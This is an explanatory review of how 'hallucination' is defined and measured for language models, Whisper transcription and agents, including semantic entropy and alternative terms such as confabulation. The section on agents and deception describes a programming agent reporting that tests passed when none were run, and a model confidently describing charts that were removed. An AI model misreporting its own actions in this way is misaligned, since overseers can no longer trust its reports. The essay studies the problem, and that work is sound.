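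The design explains part of this pattern. If a model has to fill 25 places and has run out of correct answers, it must fill each remaining place with a repetition or a new false answer, so one kind of failure rises as the other falls. Repetition also can't come first, because there is nothing yet to repeat. But the design probably doesn't explain everything, because the trend persisted when the researchers stopped asking for a fixed number of answers. From smaller to larger Pythia models, repetitions then fell from 16.4 to 9.7 per question and hallucinations rose from 2.9 to 6.2.

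The experiment is good evidence that a lack of knowledge can lead to either loops or falsehoods, and that suppressing one can increase the other. It doesn't show that every loop or falsehood starts this way. Some earlier researchers had used unusual inputs to obtain passages copied from the training data. Ivgi and colleagues also looked for such passages and found none, so the accurate email address in the survey's definition probably needs a different explanation.

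### The argument for separate categories

Even Ivgi and colleagues label the three behaviours separately. Without separate labels, they could not have found that one behaviour replaces another. A single combined count would not distinguish a large model that invents ten colours from a small one that writes "blue" ten more times.

A reader who sees "blue" eleven times knows that the list is useless after the first few lines, but one who sees "purple", "orange" and "white" may believe that the Olympic rings have those colours. Ivgi and colleagues warn that removing repetition can replace an obvious failure with a subtle one. A single count of both kinds of failure would not show this change, so a developer could report a lower hallucination rate after making the remaining failures more dangerous.

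Loops and false details also have to be detected differently. A short program can find a loop by counting repeated phrases, but it needs a reference to find a false colour. Low probabilities are the best warning sign for hallucinated translations, but loops may have high probabilities, because a phrase becomes more probable each time it recurs. Raunak and colleagues built an automatic detector that caught very few loops. It looked for repeated phrases, or for identical translations of different sources, only among the 1% of translations least similar in meaning to their sources, and looping translations were seldom in that group.

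The two positions are compatible. A shared cause is a good reason to study the failures together, as Ivgi and colleagues do. But people who use the models need to know which failure they are likely to see, so a shared cause is a weak reason to count them together.

### Speech recognition

Speech recognition is a good test of this because the same program often makes both mistakes. Whisper, OpenAI's widely used transcription model, has an encoder that turns sound into numbers and a decoder that writes the text. The decoder works much like a language model that also receives the encoder's numbers. When a recording contains no speech, the decoder often writes something anyway, which is unusually close to the psychiatric meaning of hallucination.

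In the best-known study, from 2024, Koenecke and colleagues used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings for research on the language disorder aphasia. According to the summary in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026), about 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said, and 38% of those were harmful, for example because they described violence or invented associations between people. The rate of invented text was higher for speakers with longer pauses, which are a symptom of aphasia. A doctor would hardly trust a transcript that repeated the same three words for half a page, but would have no reason to doubt an invented sentence.

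Speech recognition researchers disagree about whether loops of repeated text count as hallucinations. Frieske and Shi keep the two separate. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) class loops as a type of hallucination and give the example "Welcome to the New York City City of New York City of New York".

For recordings without speech, the disagreement hardly affects the number of hallucinations counted. Barański and colleagues ran Whisper on 301,317 such files, including animal noises, traffic and silence, and it produced words or numbers for 40.3% of them. All of that text was wrong, whether or not it looped, and only 9.1% of it did. The most common outputs were "thank you" and "thanks for watching", which Whisper presumably learned from the captions of online videos.

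Whether loops count as hallucinations matters much more when a recording contains speech. The researchers took clips that Whisper had transcribed correctly and added other sounds before or after the speech. They counted a transcript as hallucinated if it contained a loop or a phrase from their list of Whisper's common inventions. By that definition, 21.1% of the transcripts were hallucinated. Of those, 80.3% contained loops and 21.6% contained a listed phrase. Counting only the listed phrases would have given a rate of about 4.6% (21.6% of 21.1%). That would miss any invented sentence that wasn't on the list, but most of the difference between the two rates comes from counting loops.

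Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) provide a recent example in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*. They silenced 30% of each of about 26,000 recordings and counted the insertions, which are words in the transcript that correspond to nothing the speaker said. They sorted these into loops, small grammatical words such as "the", and invented content. In one case of invented content, "grow sea monkeys" became "go and see what happens". For Whisper-small, 86% of the 51,797 insertions were loops.

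| Model | Inserted words | Share in loops | Inserted words outside loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-small | 51,797 | 86% | about 7,300 |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 10,365 | 35% | about 6,700 |
| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | 4,552 | 30% | about 3,200 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 1,353 | 3% | about 1,300 |

Whisper-small inserted five times as many words as Whisper-large-v3, but almost the same number when loops are excluded. It inserted 38 times as many words as Qwen3-ASR with loops included, and between five and six times as many without them. Loops account for 86% of the words Whisper-small inserted, but not necessarily for 86% of its faulty transcripts, because a single looping transcript can contribute hundreds of words.

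Even among the remaining insertions, only some are invented content. On undamaged recordings of speakers with Indian accents, Whisper-large-v3 inserted 495 words, of which 43% were in loops, 48% were small grammatical words and 9.3%, or about 46 words, were invented content. Ginjala and colleagues call all these insertions hallucination, but only the invented content resembles what worried Koenecke and colleagues.

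Zolkepli writes that published rates for the same model and the same audio differ more than tenfold, depending on whether researchers count only outputs that contain words or any output, even a lone full stop. Zolkepli gives no examples of such rates, and the gap in the study's own measurements is much smaller. Counting any output less than doubled the rate for each of the five models tested. Whisper-large-v3, for example, produced words for 61.9% of 42 silent clips and some output for 100%.

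The choice of which outputs to count can have a larger effect. Whisper estimates the probability that a recording contains no speech and can discard its own text if that probability is high. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) counts only the text that remains after this filter. It reports a rate of 21.35% for Whisper-large-v3 on clips without speech from a collection called FSD50K. It gives exactly the same rate for Whisper-small, which may be a copying error. Zolkepli counted all outputs with words and found 89.9% on clips from the same collection, but the two studies selected different clips, so the comparison is rough. The rate also depends on the kind of sound. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala found 44.25% for Whisper-large-v3 on one set of environmental sounds and 76.08% on a set of city noises.

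### Whether the same repairs work

Repairing one of the two faults, loops or inventions, sometimes helps with the other, as we would expect if they were a single fault. Barański and colleagues used a separate program to remove the parts without speech before Whisper transcribed the audio, and the share of transcripts with either fault fell from 21.3% to 0.2%. This fits Zolkepli's view that both faults arise when the sound gives the decoder too little information and it relies on learned language patterns instead.

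Other changes affect loops and invented text differently. In another test by Barański and colleagues, widening Whisper's beam search from one partial transcript to five left loops at about 15% of transcripts but tripled the share with a common invented phrase, from about 5% to 15%. When the added noise overlapped the speech, loops also increased, but much less than the phrases did. Zolkepli tested two versions of Whisper that developers in Malaysia had trained partly on recordings without speech. They invented words during silence in 35.7% and 16.7% of clips, compared with 61.9% for Whisper-large-v3. But when a speaker did repeat something, they were far more likely to keep repeating it. In the worst 5% of those clips, they wrote at least 55 and 73 times as many repetitions as the speaker had said, while Whisper-large-v3 usually got the number right. The Malaysian versions also differ from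 the original in other ways, so the recordings without speech may not be responsible, but the result shows that a model can improve on one fault and be much worse on the other.

Loops and invented words may also depend on different parts of the network. In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) took 102 recordings that tended to send Whisper-large-v3 into loops and replaced the activity of one component at a time with activity from a recording that caused no loop. Changing a single layer of the part that connects the text to the sound stopped 76% of the loops. Changing the feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately, had no measurable effect. Zolkepli found nearly the reverse for invented words. In all 15 comparisons, retraining the feed-forward layers along with the attention layers made the model produce less text on recordings without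 speech than retraining the attention layers alone, provided that the training data also included real examples of the phrases Whisper tends to invent. Temporarily replacing activity and retraining a model are different experiments, so these results don't prove that there are two separate mechanisms. Developers still have a practical reason to record loops and inventions separately, because they couldn't tell from a combined rate which part of the model to work on.

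## False statements by chat assistants

Someone who suspects that Whisper has invented a sentence can check it against the recording, but a question to a chat assistant usually comes with no source to check the answer against. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a user asks who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, and the model answers Haruki Murakami. The prize went to Jon Fosse, but a reader can't tell that from the question alone.

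When people began to use "hallucination" for false statements by chat assistants, they judged the output against facts about the world rather than against a source text. Several definitions also required the system to state the falsehood confidently, a condition that researchers studying summarization had not imposed.

### How the wording changed from 2021 to 2023

Chatbot researchers only gradually stopped judging hallucination against a source text. Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) studied chatbots that are supposed to base their replies on a passage of background text. Their annotators counted a statement as hallucinated if the passage didn't support it, even if it was true, although the paper's abstract describes hallucinations as "factually invalid statements". By the annotators' rule, over 60% of the responses in the standard conversation datasets were hallucinated, and models trained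 on them hallucinated even more. The result resembles the earlier one for BBC journalists, who also added things they knew.

Facebook (now Meta) had already defined hallucination without reference to a source in July 2021. Facebook AI Research wrote in *Blender Bot 2.0* (2021), its announcement of a chatbot that could search the internet, that earlier models "hallucinate knowledge", meaning that they "confidently state information that isn't correct". This definition has both new features, since it compares statements with the world and describes them as confident.

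Facebook's definition of hallucination, a confident statement of incorrect information, also covers more than the company seems to have intended. The announcement mentions models that still placed the American football player Tom Brady with the New England Patriots after he had moved to Tampa Bay. Facebook attributed this to out-of-date training data and introduced hallucination as a separate and worse problem. But the models were confidently stating something that was no longer correct, which fits the definition.

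Some histories attribute a neater phrase, "confident statements that are not true", to this 2021 release, but the announcement doesn't contain it. *Hallucination (artificial intelligence)*, a Wikipedia article as it stood in May 2023, links the phrase to BlenderBot 3, which Meta released in August 2022. That is more likely. A reader's comment under Language Log's *Eliza reborn?* (2022), a post on a linguistics blog, quotes nearly the same words from Meta's list of questions and answers about BlenderBot 3: "the bot confidently says something that is not true". (The same reader objected that in people this is called confabulation.)

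In November 2022, two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Meta opened a public demonstration of Galactica, a language model trained on 48 million scientific papers, textbooks and lecture notes, along with other reference material. The paper describing it, *Galactica* (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022), defines "hallucination" quite differently from Facebook. It compares storing knowledge in a model's internal numbers with looking it up in documents, and uses "hallucination" for the risk that "models may blend information together". This describes a process inside the model and mentions neither truth nor confidence. The paper pairs this risk with a benefit, "association", the ability to make new connections between pieces of knowledge. A blend that happened to be true would presumably count as a successful association, in which case someone still has to check a blend against the world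 to know whether it is an association or a hallucination.

According to AI Business' *Meta’s Galactica AI Criticized as ‘Dangerous’ for Science*, every output from the public demonstration of Galactica carried a warning that language models "are prone to hallucinate text". Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, asked it about subjects he knew and found the answers wrong or biased, though they "sounded right and authoritative". In one answer, Galactica attributed a nonexistent paper, complete with a code repository, to a real researcher at Meta. Meta withdrew the demonstration within days.

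OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) tried to accommodate both the older senses and the new one. Its appended system card, a document in which a developer describes a model's risks and the tests it has run, defines hallucination as content that is "nonsensical or untruthful in relation to certain sources". That is very close to the definition in the survey by Ji and colleagues, except that "untruthful" has replaced "unfaithful". A footnote then separates two kinds:

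- **Closed-domain:** the user tells the model to use only the information in a given text, and the model adds something that isn't there.
- **Open-domain:** the model "confidently provides false information about the world" without reference to any particular text.

Closed-domain hallucination is therefore a failure of faithfulness to the source, while open-domain hallucination is a failure of factuality and must also be stated confidently. If an article about a chameleon doesn't say which city a park is in, a summary that places the park in Cardiff would be a closed-domain hallucination, even if the model hedged and the park really is there.

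On OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-4 scored 29 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 at avoiding closed-domain hallucinations and 19 points higher at avoiding open-domain ones. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) suggests why the closed-domain kind might be easier to reduce. If the source is available, a program can compare each output with it and discard those that don't match, so there is no statistical reason why such errors must persist. For an open question, the program has no such source. The argument seems right in principle, but annotators have trouble agreeing about summaries, which suggests that the comparison is harder than it sounds.

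Outside research, "hallucination" usually came to mean a false statement made confidently. After the BlenderBot 2 release, InfoQ (2021), a site for software developers, explained that models hallucinate "by stating as fact things that are verifiably false". General news outlets began explaining the term too once ChatGPT had made chatbots familiar. The Verge used the phrase "making up information" in February 2023, and CNBC wrote in May of models "fabricating information entirely, but behaving as if spouting facts". In November the Cambridge Dictionary made "hallucinate" its word of the year, with a new sense in which an artificial intelligence "produces false information".

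| Definition | What does the checker compare the output with? | Must the output be confident? |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook AI Research, 2021 | The world | Yes |
| Taylor and colleagues, 2022 | Not stated | No |
| *GPT-4 Technical Report*, closed-domain | The supplied text | No |
| *GPT-4 Technical Report*, open-domain | The world | Yes |
| Cambridge Dictionary, 2023 | The world | No |

None of these definitions explicitly requires fluency, probably because everyone took it for granted by 2021. They also set no minimum severity, so if a chatbot confidently gives one wrong middle name in a long biography, that counts as a hallucination under all three definitions that refer to the world.

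### Six hard cases

A chatbot that invents a prizewinner is hallucinating under all of these definitions. The definitions differ on other mistakes, particularly if we include the one in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (2023), "fabricated text that is not grounded in the training data". *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* also defines hallucination relative to the training data. Both papers call such errors open-domain hallucinations. OpenAI used the same term but defined it relative to facts about the world.

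| Output | Confident and untrue? | Not grounded in the training data? | Not in a supplied text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People use only 10% of their brains | Yes | No | No text supplied |
| 17 × 24 = 418 | Yes | Probably | No text supplied |
| Bigfoot's toenail clippings treat psoriasis | Yes | Probably | Only the premise is in the prompt |
| A citation of an article that doesn't exist | Yes | Yes | No text supplied |
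| A story about a dragon, written on request | No | Yes, read literally | No text supplied |
| A false date copied from a web page | Yes | Perhaps | No |

*Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* uses the claim about brains, a common misconception, as its example of a "grounded" error, because the model learned it from text where people had often repeated it. The distinction between grounded errors and inventions matters to developers, who might remove a misconception by cleaning the training data but can't remove an invention that way. It doesn't help a reader who believes the false claim. Outsiders would also find it hard to apply, because they would have to search the training data, which companies rarely publish.

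This disagreement would disappear if the training data contained nothing false, because no false statement could then be grounded in it. Galactica came closer to that than most models because Meta chose its training texts with care. Its largest version still chose the right answer only 26% of the time on TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions that many people get wrong. Taylor and colleagues conclude that poor data alone doesn't explain why models do badly on this test.

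A chat assistant that gives a product as 418 when it is 408 has made an arithmetic slip. The answer is false information, so the Cambridge definition includes it. In May 2023, OpenAI also described models' logical mistakes as hallucinations. But it's doubtful that the word adds anything here. The model hasn't invented a person, an event or a document, and anyone with a calculator can find the error. The remedy is also different. Taylor and colleagues used training examples for Galactica in which a small computer program does the difficult calculations. That would not stop the model from inventing a paper.

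A model can add false details to a false premise from the user. AI Weirdness, a blog about the odd behaviour of AI systems, gave Galactica the opening words of a sentence about "FDA-approved medicinal uses for Bigfoot's toenail clippings", and Galactica completed it with leg ulcers, nerve pain and psoriasis. Completing a sentence left Galactica little room to correct the premise. A chat assistant that receives the same words as a question can answer that there are no such uses, so a false answer from it is less excusable.

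Liu and colleagues deal with false premises by ranking the references in advance, with documents above the user's claims. In their example, a user writes that Freedonia lies on the east coast, above New York, and asks for its capital. The system retrieves a document describing Freedonia as a fictional country in a 1933 film, with no real capital. The model answers that the capital is Freedstadt and that two million people live in Freedonia. Under the ranking, "Freedstadt" is a hallucination but the population is not, because the document doesn't settle it and its truth is therefore "unknown". This is odd, because the model made up both, and researchers who study summaries would call the population an extrinsic hallucination.

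**An invented citation** is the clearest case of hallucination, because the article doesn't exist in the world and isn't in the training data. Even here, requiring that a hallucination be stated confidently can change a comparison between models. *ChatGPT as Research Scientist* (2024) tested two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, as research librarians, and separately counted the cases where their answers acknowledged that a reference was fictional.

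| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Invented references among 500 presented as real | 36.0% | 5.4% |
| Invented references among all references | 39.1% | 23.1% |
| Share of invented references that the model admitted were fictional | 12.2% | 84.3% |

GPT-3.5 hallucinated nearly seven times as often as GPT-4 if only invented references presented as real count, but less than twice as often if all invented references do. The first comparison is a better guide to harm, because a student who knows that a reference is fictional won't look for it. The second better reflects how often the model failed to supply what the user wanted. Other errors, which were counted separately from hallucinations, were about equally common in the two models, at 4.2% and 4.6%.

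A warning about false output is useful only if it is specific. Galactica's warning appeared under every output, true or false, so it didn't help readers decide which papers to look for.

People assume that a hallucination is a claim presented as fact, so they don't count the untrue sentences in a requested story about a dragon. Read literally, though, "fabricated text that is not grounded in the training data" describes any original story, and the Cambridge definition has a similar problem if "information" includes the plot. The word "confidently" in Facebook's definition partly makes the assumption explicit, but a narrator can be confident too. If a user asks for a realistic biography of an imaginary scientist and then posts it online without saying the scientist is imaginary, later readers will be misled, but the assistant did what the user asked.

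Suppose an assistant looks up when the *Titanic* sank and repeats a web page's wrong year, 1913. This is a hallucination under Facebook's definition but not under the closed-domain one.

This case has become common because many assistants now search before they answer. Facebook reported that BlenderBot 2.0 hallucinated 3.0% of the time, compared with 9.1% for its predecessor, and credited the ability to search the internet. Search can replace guesses with looked-up facts, but it also brings in other people's mistakes, and a test that checks answers only against the retrieved pages can't detect them. Liu and colleagues assume in their Freedonia example that the retrieved documents are correct, but documents from the open internet will sometimes be wrong.

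### Agents and actions that never happened

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, such as filling in a form on a website or repairing a program. It can be wrong about what is on the screen or about what it has already done. The reference for judging these errors is the state of its surroundings and the record of its own actions.

Liu and colleagues describe an agent told to click the "Submit" button on a payment form. The form has a "Confirm Payment" button and a button to cancel, but no "Submit" button. The agent writes that it will now click the Submit button and sends a click to a button that doesn't exist. Liu and colleagues count this as a hallucination because the action implies a false claim about the page. The agent also accepted a false premise from the user, whose instruction mentioned the button first. A sensible person would have clicked "Confirm Payment"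 or asked the user what to do.

Liu and colleagues distinguish this from planning errors, in which the agent has an accurate picture of the form but chooses a bad sequence of steps, and from failures to follow instructions, in which it has an accurate picture but ignores the goal. According to their summary, *MIRAGE-Bench*, a 2025 test for agents, defines hallucination more broadly, as actions that are unfaithful or inappropriate given the task instructions, the record of earlier steps or what the agent can observe. An agent that sees the right button but presses "Cancel" against the user's wishes could therefore be hallucinating under the *MIRAGE-Bench* definition but not under that of Liu and colleagues.

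The narrower version seems better. A checker already has to infer what a click implies about the page, because a click is not a statement. If every inappropriate click also counts, "hallucination" just means that the agent failed, and a developer can't tell from the hallucination rate whether the agent needs a better view of the page or better judgement.

The problem is more familiar when an agent reports on its work. A programming agent might write that it ran the tests and they all passed, when the log contains no command to run any tests. The report is plausible, and the user has no source text that contradicts it. Still, it is much easier to check than a claim about a Nobel Prize, because the computer has recorded every command.

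Liu and colleagues use the same advantage in *HalluWorld* (2026), a group of tests set in simple grid worlds, chess games and computer terminals. A program keeps track of the whole world, so it can label claims automatically. If a model writes that White can capture Black's queen in one move, the program can check the position and find a pawn in the way. The same sentence might be true two moves later, so a fixed list of correct answers wouldn't work. The tests can also withhold information from the model, for example by giving it the list of moves but not the board.

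One way to avoid hallucinating is to say less. An agent that can't find the Submit button for a payment makes no false claim if it reports that it is unsure how to continue. But as Liu and colleagues point out, the payment still hasn't gone through. An agent's hallucination rate should therefore be reported with its success rate, much as CHAIR should be reported with recall.

### Where hallucination ends and deception begins

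Deception, in the ordinary sense, involves trying to make someone believe what the speaker thinks is false. A hallucinating patient isn't lying, and using the same word for a chatbot's false statements suggests that the chatbot isn't lying either. The programming agent's false report about the tests makes that harder to accept. The agent might have lost track of a long task, produced the sentence that usually ends such reports in its training data, or registered that it hadn't run the tests and covered this up. The log would look the same in all three cases.

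In the 2022 discussion on Language Log, another reader argued that the chatbots of the time had no internal model of reality that could separate hallucinating from lying. *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* provides some evidence against the strongest form of this view. The researchers took references that a model had produced and asked the same model, in separate conversations, who wrote them. Its answers were often correct for real works, but for invented ones they tended to change from one conversation to the next. The model therefore contained information that could distinguish real references from invented ones, and the researchers could extract it without a search engine.

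The model therefore "knew" in a weak sense. But it took repeated questioning to reveal this, and the experiment doesn't show that the model used the information when it wrote the false citation. A person who gives three different answers when asked three times who wrote a book is either bluffing or confused, and the answers alone don't show which.

Liu and colleagues reserve "hallucination" for an incorrect picture of the world. They exclude what they call incentive errors, in which a model may register its own uncertainty but has learned to sound sure. (OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, by contrast, treats the habit of guessing as a main reason for hallucination.) Their formal definition doesn't make this distinction, because it depends only on the output. If a model has accurate information about the Nobel Prize but answers "Murakami" because training has rewarded confident guesses,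 the error is a hallucination under the formal definition but not under their explanation of it.

The formal version is the more practical of the two. A checker can compare a claim with the world, but seldom has good evidence about what the model had registered before making it. It makes sense to first record that the claim is false and then investigate the cause, especially as different causes call for different responses. Better information should help an agent that has lost track of its work, but wouldn't help one that already had the information and wrote something else.

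Developers do not always draw the line between hallucination and deception where a researcher on hallucination would expect it. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, published in August 2025, reports the two separately. It measures hallucination by the share of factual claims that are wrong and the share of responses with a major error. It defines deception as a response that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took. This definition would cover the false report about the tests whether or not the model had lost track of what it had done.

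In one of the deception tests, OpenAI took questions about scientific charts and removed the charts. Its earlier model o3 still gave confident answers about the missing images around 87% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. Researchers who work on image captioning would call this object hallucination. "Deception" is a fair name if the model's written reasoning notes that no chart is attached and the reply describes one anyway. If the reasoning discusses the bars and axes as though they were there, the comparison with psychiatric hallucination fits unusually well.

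## Confabulation, fabrication and bullshit as replacement terms

When a model describes a chart that isn't there, its error resembles a psychiatric hallucination much more than most false answers do. An assistant that names the wrong prizewinner hasn't misperceived anything, so many critics think "hallucination" is the wrong word and have proposed alternatives. Each alternative is partly a claim about what the software does, such as filling a gap in its knowledge or ignoring the truth, and researchers can test some of these claims against how models behave.

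### Confabulation

In medicine, confabulation is a false account that a person gives without intending to deceive. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a way of bridging gaps in knowledge, and adds that clinicians use the word for statements that result from brain damage and don't fit a patient's history or present situation. For example, a patient who has spent a month on a hospital ward might describe a day at the office when asked about yesterday.

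The argument for using this word for chatbots has four steps:

1. A hallucination is a perception without a stimulus.
2. A language model that answers a question doesn't perceive anything.
3. When it lacks the information, it often produces a plausible answer anyway, with no intention to deceive.
4. In people, this is confabulation.

*Confabulation* (2024), a paper on the possible value of language model hallucinations, argues that the word "confabulation" avoids suggesting that the models have sensory experiences or even consciousness, and that it is more considerate towards people with mental health disorders. NIST, the US standards agency, has also chosen the term.

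The second step is weaker than it was when chatbots handled only text. Whisper transcribes speech from silent recordings, and vision-language models describe objects that aren't in the photograph. These systems take sensory input and misreport it, which is at least similar to hallucinating, whether or not they perceive anything.

The main objection to replacing "hallucination" with "confabulation" is that "confabulation" also implies a mind, in this case one with a faulty memory. *Confabulation* concedes that both words are anthropomorphic analogies from psychiatry. In the blog post *Just noise in the neurons*, von Csefalvay calls "confabulation" "just as bad", because it means something close to lying in everyday speech and a cognitive dysfunction in technical use.

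The reference to memory seems the less serious problem, since people have long spoken of computer memory without thinking that computers remember as people do, and language models do store facts. "Dysfunction" is harder to defend, because a patient who confabulates has a damaged brain, whereas a model that invents a birthday is working normally. It chooses the tokens of a false date by the same procedure as those of a true one. "Confabulation" therefore suggests that a properly working model wouldn't invent facts, which nothing in pretraining supports.

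*Confabulation* notes that many researchers use the two words interchangeably. When they do, the new word changes the tone of a paper but not what they measure.

### Confabulations as arbitrary wrong answers

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) narrowed "confabulation" to fluent claims that are "both wrong and arbitrary" and proposed a way to detect them. An answer is arbitrary if it depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that starts the software's random choices. Given identical instructions, a model asked what the drug sotorasib targets might sometimes correctly name the protein variant KRAS G12C and sometimes wrongly name KRAS G12D.

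This definition leaves out consistent errors. If a model always answers that people use only 10% of their brains because it learned this from its training data, the answer is wrong but not arbitrary. Farquhar and colleagues also exclude systematic failures of reasoning and cases where a model "lies" in pursuit of a reward. They think these errors have different causes and that it is unhelpful to call them all hallucinations.

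The obvious way to find arbitrary answers is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. But "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings of text with the same meaning, so a program that compares wordings will find disagreement where there is none. The researchers therefore measured disagreement between meanings:

1. The model answers the question ten times, and only the random seed changes.
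2. A second language model compares the answers, taking the question into account. If two answers each imply the other, they go into the same group.
3. The program adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group and rescales the totals so that they sum to 1. This gives P(*c*), the probability of each meaning *c*.
4. It then calculates the *semantic entropy*:

semantic entropy = −Σ P(*c*) × ln P(*c*)

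The sum runs over all the groups. If every answer has the same meaning, the semantic entropy is 0, and it rises as the answers spread over more meanings. Some companies don't reveal their models' probabilities, so a simpler version uses the share of the ten answers in each group as P(*c*). It performed about as well.

Suppose a model answers the sotorasib question ten times and words every answer differently. Six answers mean G12C and four mean G12D. By the simpler version, the semantic entropy is

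−(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4) ≈ 0.67

The table compares this with two other possible results. The middle column treats each wording as a separate answer.

| What the ten answers mean | Entropy of the wordings | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All ten name G12C | 2.30 | 0 |
| Six name G12C and four name G12D | 2.30 | 0.67 |
| Each names a different target | 2.30 | 2.30 |

The entropy of the wordings is the same in all three rows, so it can't distinguish a settled answer from ten guesses.

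Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on six open models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families. The questions came from five collections covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and school mathematics. The researchers withheld any background passages that came with the questions, because the models made too few errors with them. They checked how well semantic entropy and three other methods predicted which answers were wrong.

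| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| Probability the model gives to its answer being true | 0.698 |
| Entropy that ignores meaning | 0.691 |
| A classifier trained on the model's internal activity | 0.687 |

The score is the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen correct answer as more certain than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. Semantic entropy scored between 0.78 and 0.81 for every model family and size. It also needs no training examples, whereas the trained classifier did worse on questions unlike those it was trained on.

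The researchers adapted the method to longer texts by having GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little else about them online. They extracted 150 factual claims, turned each into questions that the claim would answer, and had GPT-4 answer every question three times. Claims with high semantic entropy were more likely to be false, and the method worked better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

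These experiments measured only whether answers were wrong, which is half of the definition. Farquhar and colleagues argue that the scores understate how well the method detects confabulations, because some of the wrong answers were consistent errors, which it was not designed to find. They also infer that confabulations made up a large share of the errors. That is plausible for these models, which answered obscure questions from memory, but it may not hold for an assistant that searches the web first.

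The method gives no warning about the 10% myth if a model repeats it every time. It can also flag correct answers. In the example above, six users out of ten would get the right target along with a warning. That warning is reasonable because they were lucky. Other false alarms come from how the program groups answers. When the researchers asked Llama 2 when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave "1998" and others "1 October 1998". The program counted these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer.

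This definition avoids most of the argument about minds, because anyone can ask a question ten times without deciding whether the model has a memory. But it differs from the clinical concept, since a patient who told the same false story every day would still be confabulating. Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" differently, even though Yarin Gal co-wrote both papers. They apply it to confident errors that no rephrasing or change of settings corrects, which would exclude the sotorasib error.

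### Bullshit

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" for speech produced without concern for whether it is true. A liar has to pay attention to the truth to avoid it, whereas a student who bluffs through a seminar without having done the reading can ignore it and may say something true by luck.

In 2024 the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued that this describes ChatGPT. As The Decoder, a news site about AI, explains, they distinguish "hard" bullshit, in which the speaker tries to deceive listeners about his or her intentions, from "soft" bullshit, in which the speaker simply doesn't care about the truth. Their argument is roughly this:

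1. Any statement produced with indifference to its truth is bullshit.
2. Developers design language models to produce convincing text, not to represent the world.
3. The models are therefore indifferent to the truth of what they produce.
4. So their output is at least soft bullshit.

The three philosophers only tentatively claim that it is also hard bullshit, because that depends on whether a model can have intentions. They reject "hallucination" because a language model perceives nothing, and they worry that the word will lead people to try the wrong fixes. People who think a chatbot is misperceiving the world may expect to fix it by connecting it to real sources, which Hicks and his co-authors thought hadn't worked very well. That judgment now looks too pessimistic, at least for search, which had already reduced hallucinations in Facebook's 2021 chatbot.

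The conclusion applies to true statements as well as false ones. If a model correctly writes that the *Titanic* sank in 1912, that is as much bullshit as if it had written 1913. Pearson considers this breadth an advantage. "Hallucination" makes a false answer sound like an exception to a generally accurate process, while "bullshit" draws attention to the process, which is geared toward producing text that sounds right. Pearson would like people to use "hallucination" this broadly too, as Baker and Kanade did. According to Pearson, the biologists Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu had also proposed the term "bullshit".

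Calling a chatbot's output "bullshit" is a useful warning to someone who trusts it too much. But the term can't replace "hallucination" in most research because it applies to good and bad answers alike, which would make every model's bullshit rate 100%.

The second step is the most doubtful. In a published reply, *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, Fisher (2024) argues that models can bullshit, meaning they can answer a factual question with content they haven't first assessed for truth. Fisher adds that they need not do so with appropriate guardrails, so the tendency depends on the particular model. This seems right. The second step describes pretraining well, but developers later reward models for correct answers too, so convincing text is no longer the only aim.

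There is also evidence that models contain information about their own uncertainty. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that language models are better at "knowing what they don't know" than earlier work suggested. The researchers who questioned models about their own invented references came to a similar view. This doesn't refute the charge of bullshit, because the bluffing student also knows they haven't done the reading. The information counts against indifference to truth only if it affects what the model writes.

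In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found circuits in their model Claude that make it decline to answer by default. When Claude has enough information about the subject, other activity suppresses these circuits and it answers. Sometimes this suppression happens by mistake, for example when Claude recognises a person's name but has little information about that person, and Claude gives a plausible but false answer. Because Claude's decision to answer depends partly on whether it has the information, "indifferent" describes it poorly, even if it often fails.

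*Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, a post on a Springer Nature site, raises a different problem, that Frankfurt's category is partly moral. We blame a student who bluffs because the student could have done the reading or admitted to not doing it. Hicks and his co-authors can reply that soft bullshit requires only a lack of concern for truth, but a thermometer has no such concern either. Nobody calls its readings bullshit, because its makers designed it to follow the temperature. The important question about a language model is how closely its output follows the facts. This is a matter of degree, and researchers can measure it without settling whether the model cares about truth.

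### Fabrication and "undesirable output"

"Fabrication" implies that the model produced something with no counterpart in the world or in its source. The term seems popular among researchers; Kim and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 40.46% of respondents preferred it. United Nations University suggests "data-driven fabrication", "model confabulation" and "factual inconsistency".

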